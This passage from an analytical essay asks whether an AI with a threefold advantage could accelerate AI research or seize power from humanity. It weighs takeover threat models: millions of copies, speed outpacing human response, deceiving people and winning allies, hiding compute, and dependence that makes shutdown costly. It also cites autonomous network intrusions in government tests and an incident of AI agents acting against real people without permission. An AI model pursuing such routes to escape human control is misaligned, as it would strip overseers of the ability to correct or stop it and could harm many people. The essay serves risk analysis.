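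More code and more experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress. For a more direct look at progress, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

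People disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about fivefold. The last column of the table assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which people work.

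| Estimate | Speed of work needed to double progress | Progress with threefold speed |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.2 times |

If METR is right that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, Anthropic's estimate would imply that staff were already working tens of times as fast, so the estimate was probably too pessimistic.

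AI could double the pace of progress without starting a process that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of staff and chips stopped growing. They roughly estimate that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Claude quadrupled productivity over that period, as Anthropic's staff guessed, the gain was only 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. The gain per point seems to be increasing, though, so acceleration may become self-sustaining later.

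### Chips, factories and electricity

Software can improve within days, but more computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount of work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year. Greater efficiency contributes a factor of ten and additional hardware a factor of 2.5. At those rates, the total triples in about four months, but tripling would take about 14 months if only the amount of hardware grew.

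The hardware estimate still looks right. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also finds that the computing power of chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year, though it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Chipmakers need new factories to sustain this growth. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Even in a finished factory, making an advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. A system that thinks three times as fast could plan the factory and find faults faster, but most manufacturing steps would take as long as before.

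Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly than computing power. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is growth of about 16% a year. If the total computing power of the chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, it will rise almost a hundredfold in five years. Both trends can continue only if chips use far less energy per operation.

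Connecting to the grid causes some of the longest delays. Power plants that opened in the United States in 2023 had typically applied for their connection about five years earlier. Local opposition adds to the problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Companies can avoid some of these delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis after 122 days of work. It moved into an empty factory and used mobile gas turbines until the grid could supply enough power. Ordinary people found these shortcuts, and a more intelligent system might find many more. But turbines also come from factories with limited capacity, so not every company can use them to avoid waiting for the grid.

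The limits on electricity and chips are still some way off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they ran into power shortages and other limits. That would take about six years at the paper's growth rate of 4.5-fold a year.

### Zeiss's mirrors and unwritten know-how

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. These machines print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machines use mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, every one a few nanometres thick. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be less than a millimetre tall. Each mirror reflects about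 70% of the light, so only about 2% is left after eleven reflections.

A competitor with the complete drawings would know what shape the mirror should be, but not necessarily how to make it. Technicians polish the surface, measure it, remove a few more atoms and measure it again. By doing this they learn how the glass bends under its own weight, how the coating pulls on it and which odd measurements to ignore. Nobody has written all of this down, partly because the people who know it may not realise that they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

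In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Published papers described the design, but no laboratory got the laser to work from written information alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. The people trying to copy the laser were trained physicists, and it was far simpler than Zeiss's mirrors.

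China has tried to overcome the same obstacle with many people and a lot of money. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Precise optics were among the main difficulties. The case suggests that a large effort can recover unwritten know-how, especially if it hires people who have some of it, but that doing so takes years.

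A more intelligent system would probably need fewer attempts, because it could learn more from each failed mirror. It might also learn from sensors and video in Zeiss's workshops, if Zeiss allowed it. Without that access, it would have to polish mirrors itself and learn from what goes wrong.

### Intelligence saturation

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, model the whole economy around such physical limits in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide production into intelligence tasks, which someone could do remotely, and physical tasks, which require a person or machine on site. They assume the two are complements, with an elasticity taken from research on labour and capital in manufacturing.

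The model uses the same kind of formula as the table on thinking and computing power, so the returns to intelligence level off in the same way when the amount of physical work is fixed. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, compares this to a baseball player with an infinitely capable brain, who would still miss balls that were too fast or too far away for the player's arms.

Some of their evidence is weak for this purpose. For example, they point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. But we can infer little about a system that could redesign the factories from differences between people.

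The most important objection, from a reader's comment under Kording's essay, is that AI would speed up physical work too if robots mainly lack intelligence rather than better hardware. There is some evidence for this. In 2024, Stanford researchers showed a two-armed robot on wheels cooking and cleaning while a person steered it, so the hardware could already do more than the software could make it do. The commenter also mentions factory automation designed by AI.

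Physical capacity would then have its own feedback loop. If robots and the factories that make them doubled in number every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years, and intelligence would have far more machinery to direct. Returns to intelligence would still level off for any given amount of machinery, but at a higher level as the machinery grew. How much this helps depends on the doubling time. Existing factories would have to build the first robots, and a loop that includes mines, power stations and Zeiss's mirrors could take many years to complete. Cunningham and colleagues describe a simpler loop that already exists, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips.

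### How far chips are from the Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*k*<sub>B</sub> × *T* × ln 2

Here *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, uses about 1,000 watts to perform up to 2.25 × 10^15 calculations per second with 16-bit numbers. Each calculation therefore takes

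1,000 / (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 4.4 × 10^−13 joules

which is 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. A calculation with 16-bit numbers erases many bits, because the chip discards intermediate results. If it erases a thousand, the chip still uses about 150,000 times the minimum. Energy use could fall to a third almost eleven times in a row before reaching that limit. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased less could in principle use even less energy.

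Today's kind of transistor will stop improving much earlier. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips built from such transistors could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then, which is nearly five triplings. Going further would probably require a different technology, with new factories and new unwritten know-how.

The speed of light already affects how engineers design large computers. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, and in that time a processor running at three billion cycles per second completes about 10,000 cycles. Engineers therefore keep chips that exchange a lot of data close together, which also concentrates the heat they have to remove. Better designs can reduce how often distant chips need to communicate, but they cannot make signals travel faster than light.

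## Taking power from humanity

An AI that tried to take power over people would face opponents who could notice what it was doing, adapt, and switch off its computers. Taking power here means reaching a position where the AI can carry out its decisions and people can no longer stop or correct it. An AI might do this without killing anyone, and it might cause a catastrophe that killed millions without gaining control.

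Greater intelligence could give an AI power in three ways, which match Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. The AI might have abilities that no group of people has, however large. It might have ordinary abilities but use them so fast that people respond too late. Or it might run as millions of copies, each with ordinary abilities and ordinary speed.

A single system with a threefold advantage would probably not get far by any of these routes. If the advantage means threefold odds of success, it excludes new abilities by definition. If it means threefold resources, it might produce a new ability, such as the skill to build Drexler's nanomachines, but nobody knows. The effect of threefold speed is easier to estimate. A machine can work all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works 40, so at three times human speed it does the work of about 13 employees. Thirteen capable people can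 do serious harm, but they can't control eight billion others without a lot of help.

### Speed and numbers

Thinking faster could let a system carry out a plan before people can stop it, even if the system has no ability that a person lacks. Suppose that a plan takes 90 days of thought at human speed, and that people need 60 days to notice it and agree on a response. A person would be stopped before finishing, but a system thinking three times as fast would finish in 30 days and succeed. Extra people could not shorten the thinking, because each step depends on the one before it. The advantage shrinks if the plan also involves deliveries, construction or waiting for other people's replies.

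In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack human civilisation using only the internet.

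Karnofsky's example assumes human-level AI in about 2036. At the top of Chan and colleagues' range, OpenAI's current chips could already run the equivalent of 200 million expert researchers, close to Karnofsky's figure for a single company.

A threefold advantage matters little in this argument. It makes 300 million copies as productive as 900 million, but AI hardware would provide the same increase in about 14 months at its current growth rate.

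Identical AI workers tend to make the same mistakes, so a defence that works against one may work against all of them. Their electricity use would also be hard to hide. If each copy uses 100 watts, 300 million copies use 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down servers, but thinks the AI systems could win human allies or conceal what a company's computers were doing. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since a quiet revolution can turn into open fighting as soon as the rebels see a chance of winning.

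Karnofsky's argument depends most on the supposition that AI systems work together against humanity. He leaves why they would do so for later essays. If many of them stayed loyal, people would have millions of capable AI systems on their side too.

### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace doubts that somewhat superhuman AI could easily overpower people, because people's own power does not come from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because his society has accumulated knowledge and learned to coordinate. Someone twice as intelligent as Bob gets a larger share of the technology everyone else can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

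Grace's historical example is the Manhattan Project, in which a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann joined the project, but it still took years. Grace thinks that anyone who expects a system somewhat more intelligent than a person to build better weapons than a whole society is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

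This is a strong objection to the idea that one system three times as intelligent as a person could take over, but a much weaker one to Karnofsky's scenario of millions of copies, which would form a society of their own. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She also allows that an AI only slightly better than the best person could sometimes surpass humanity as a whole. For example, if the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to level nine, humanity can't solve level ten, but a slightly better AI might.

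Power in society depends on money, rights, allies and trust as well as access to knowledge. People can refuse to let AI systems own property or hold office. If an AI's work earns money, the money goes to its owner. Even when AI systems perform well, people may prefer not to use them for sensitive work, because nobody can yet verify what they would do in every situation. Companies under pressure to cut costs may use them anyway.

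People also have tools, including AI. Grace compares a person who can multiply large numbers mentally with one who has a calculator. The first may be better at spotting bargains in a shop, but not at making a large financial decision, where the time it takes to use a calculator hardly matters. An independent AI would therefore have its greatest advantage in fast exchanges, and a much smaller one in big projects that leave people time to use their tools. A commenter replies that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person with one. That is already true in chess. In a struggle for power, though, people don't have to contribute much to the thinking if they can trust an AI to do it for them.

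Many tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, and Grace guesses that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. Contests leave more room, but one side's gain can cancel the other's. For example, brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers. This cancelling helps people only if both sides improve at about the same pace.

Grace's last piece of evidence is that clever individuals do not rule the world. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major political force. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Among Wright's law students, a lead that large would mean six or seven times the average student's odds. If the comparison holds for other skills, even an advantage of more than threefold brings little beyond a better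 salary.

However, most clever people aren't trying to seize power, and none of them can make copies of themselves. Grace also notes that taking over the world would help with many goals, but it takes so much effort that almost nobody finds it worth attempting. An AI might need less. She also points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover would apply to corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet people have kept them more or less under control. But a corporation consists of people who can refuse orders, inform the police or resign, and a company staffed by copies of one AI would lack that safeguard.

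In Grace's view, whether AI systems could take power from humanity depends largely on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. She thinks they probably could take over the world if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann. She considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern but sees no case for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

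### The Spanish conquests

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups of people have repeatedly used relatively small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. The conquerors and the conquered had essentially the same brains, so an AI with a better one might gain even more.

The Spanish victories were lopsided. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro arrived at Cajamarca, in Peru, with 168 men. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had an army of perhaps 80,000 nearby. Pizarro's men seized Atahualpa at a meeting and killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants without losing a single Spaniard.

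A threefold advantage in fighting ability would explain very little of this. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every soldier can fire at every enemy. An army's strength is then

strength = effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

so an army whose soldiers are three times as effective is no stronger than an enemy √3, or 1.73, times as large. In hand-to-hand fighting, where soldiers meet one at a time, the number isn't squared and the enemy has to be three times as large. Pizarro's men faced odds of about 476 to one. Even on the second rule, each would have had to be as effective as 476 Inca soldiers. They succeeded by capturing the one man whose orders the army obeyed, so they never had to fight it in the open.

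Horses and steel also helped the Spanish. Andean soldiers had never fought cavalry, and Spanish armour stopped many of their weapons. But by 1536 Inca commanders had learned to trap Spanish columns in mountain gorges, where horses were of little use, and crush them with boulders. In southern Chile the Mapuche took up riding. Their leader Lautaro had looked after horses for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, before defeating him in 1553. Valdivia died, and Spain never gained lasting control of Mapuche territory.

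Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs with an army made up mostly of local allies. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The following year the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of Spaniards. He returned in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. They captured the city after a siege of almost three months.

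Disease did more damage than any army. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Most Spaniards had survived it as children and were immune. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro's arrival, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought a civil war over the succession.

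Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a few hundred strangers can bring down an empire, but the Spaniards had a large advantage that was not mainly intellectual. They had ships, steel and horses that millions of people had developed over many centuries, which fits Grace's account of Alice and Bob. They also benefited from better information. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken the emperor Moctezuma hostage, while Atahualpa had apparently never heard of Moctezuma's capture.

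Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons and horses, and only four of his men are known to have survived.

Spain's allies against the Aztecs are probably the most relevant part of the story for AI. An AI would not need its own army if one country or faction expected to gain by helping it against another. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and they could not foresee that Spain would rule them all.

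### Breaking into a protected network

Computer security is one of the few parts of this debate where researchers can measure what AI does. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated networks without human help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results for its hardest network so far, which imitates that of a company doing confidential research. Unlike the earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

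Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate is probably at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some news reports compared this with was the time the institute spent building the network, so the comparison doesn't show how AI attackers compare with human ones.

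The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and that the models had a single narrow goal. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

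GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A security team that always detected an intruder and locked it out after 24 hours would stop a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra but would be too late to stop one by GPT-6.2 Astra. A real team might also slow the models down, but this test could not measure that effect.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another evaluation, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol and happens to include an example of threefold odds. The last column below converts the success rates into an odds ratio.

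| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

GPT-6 Astra's odds of solving the hard challenges are almost exactly three times the older model's. On the institute's network, the older model always failed and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Tripled odds at each step don't fully explain this difference. A model that completes a long chain of unchecked steps 80% of the time would still succeed about 50% of the time if its odds at each step were cut to a third, so GPT-6 Astra must have gained something else. The institute observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its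 earlier networks. Thesis9 notes that the older model might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Neither model solved any elite challenge, so GPT-6 Astra may still have been unable to do some of what the best human experts can.

Criminals have so far gained more from AI's speed and scale than from new abilities. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. Low cost makes such attacks easy to multiply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 similar attempts.

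Defenders benefit from the same tools. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in a single month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations take weeks to do so. Faster attackers therefore gain most against slow institutions, even when the defenders' AI is as good as the attackers'.

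An AI can act against people without planning to take over the world. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a report on a 2026 incident in which AI agents, during a routine test, took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

### Persuading people

An AI without a body could get people to act for it if it were persuasive enough. Research so far suggests that AI can match people at persuasion and sometimes beat them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders. With a difference that small, a random person who heard from the AI would be more persuaded than a random person who heard from a human about 50.6% of the time.

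That average covers studies with very different results. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to succeed tried to talk them into a particular answer in a live conversation. Claude was more persuasive, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. But its influence faded over repeated conversations, while the human persuaders' influence did not. An AI that needed someone's help for months might lose influence in the same way, though a newer model might not.

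Making models larger helps a little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far conversations with different models changed people's political attitudes. It covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues, according to a summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). A model ten times as large moved attitudes by an extra 1.59 percentage points on average. Tripling the size therefore adds

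1.59 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.76 percentage points

The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.76 points. If the trend between model size and persuasion continued, a model would have to be about 25 million times as large to double that effect through size alone.

Training can matter much more than size. An earlier version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, moved attitudes by 8.62 points, 3.14 fewer than the later version. On the study's trend, a gain that large would take a model more than 90 times larger. These results don't rule out an extremely persuasive AI, but they suggest that it would come from training a model to persuade, not simply from tripling its resources.

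Moving an opinion during a conversation is also much easier than convincing an official to hand over control. Suppose that an ordinary persuader has a 1% chance with each person. With three times the odds, the chance is 2.9%. What this is worth depends on how many people have to agree:

| What the persuader needs | Ordinary odds | Threefold odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 63% | 95% |
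| All of five particular people | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 45 million |

An ordinary persuader could also reach 95% by approaching 300 people instead of 100. But each person who refuses is a possible witness, so the more persuasive system could keep its plan secret more easily. Organisations can protect themselves by requiring several people to approve dangerous actions, as long as those people judge independently.

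Numbers matter more for ordinary politics. Ten-minute conversations with 100 million voters would take about 17 million hours, or a full year's work for more than 8,000 people. A large political party could find that many volunteers. An AI company could hold all the conversations in a week, but its opponents could do the same.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, also wrote about the question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and saw pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate damage.

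People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, widespread and adaptable. A disaster that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would still leave about 800,000 alive.

RAND's researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, gain control of physical systems that could cause it, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running without human maintenance. Greater intelligence would help most with deception and less with gaining control of physical systems, because people can restrict access to them. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the study found that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

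Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study skips the most important step, the loss of human control, after which an AI in power could take as long as it liked over anything else. This is a good objection to treating the difficulty of extinction as evidence of safety. But it doesn't show how the AI would gain power, and the need to gain access and deceive people would be an obstacle to that too.

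Ruling people is in one respect easier than killing them, because they can keep running the economy. Around 1900, about a thousand British officials administered roughly 300 million people in India. An army of mostly Indian soldiers backed them, and they could not have governed without the cooperation of Indian clerks, police and landowners. An AI that ruled through people would also depend on their obedience but would not have to replace their labour.

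### Robots, power stations and chips

An AI that could not rely on human workers would need robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, most of them fixed to a factory floor. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, or roughly 750 for each robot. If the number of robots kept growing at about 9% a year, as it was then, it would take 77 years to match today's number of workers. If it doubled every year, it would take less than ten years. A threefold advantage in designing robots could shorten that time, but people would still have to run the factories that made the first generations.

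Electricity would be a more immediate problem. Most gas power stations burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline and would soon stop if the people at the wells and pumping stations went home. Solar panels and batteries need far less attention and can last for decades, so an AI with time to prepare could use them to depend less on those workers. It would still need people or machines to install them and repair the connections.

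Chips fail too. In 2024 Meta reported that a training run on 16,384 AI chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Faults in the chips and their memory occurred at a rate equal to about 9% of the chips per year. If each of these faults destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, half the chips would still work after seven years. An AI would therefore not need new chips immediately, but it would need them eventually. Making them would require TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and the suppliers behind both, including Zeiss for mirrors, as well as know-how that nobody has written down.

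While an AI needs human technicians, it has a reason to behave, and people would have to use that time well. But companies have a commercial reason to automate the technicians' jobs. If hospitals, banks and power companies in turn become unable to function without the same AI systems, switching those systems off will do serious harm, and people may hesitate until it is too late.
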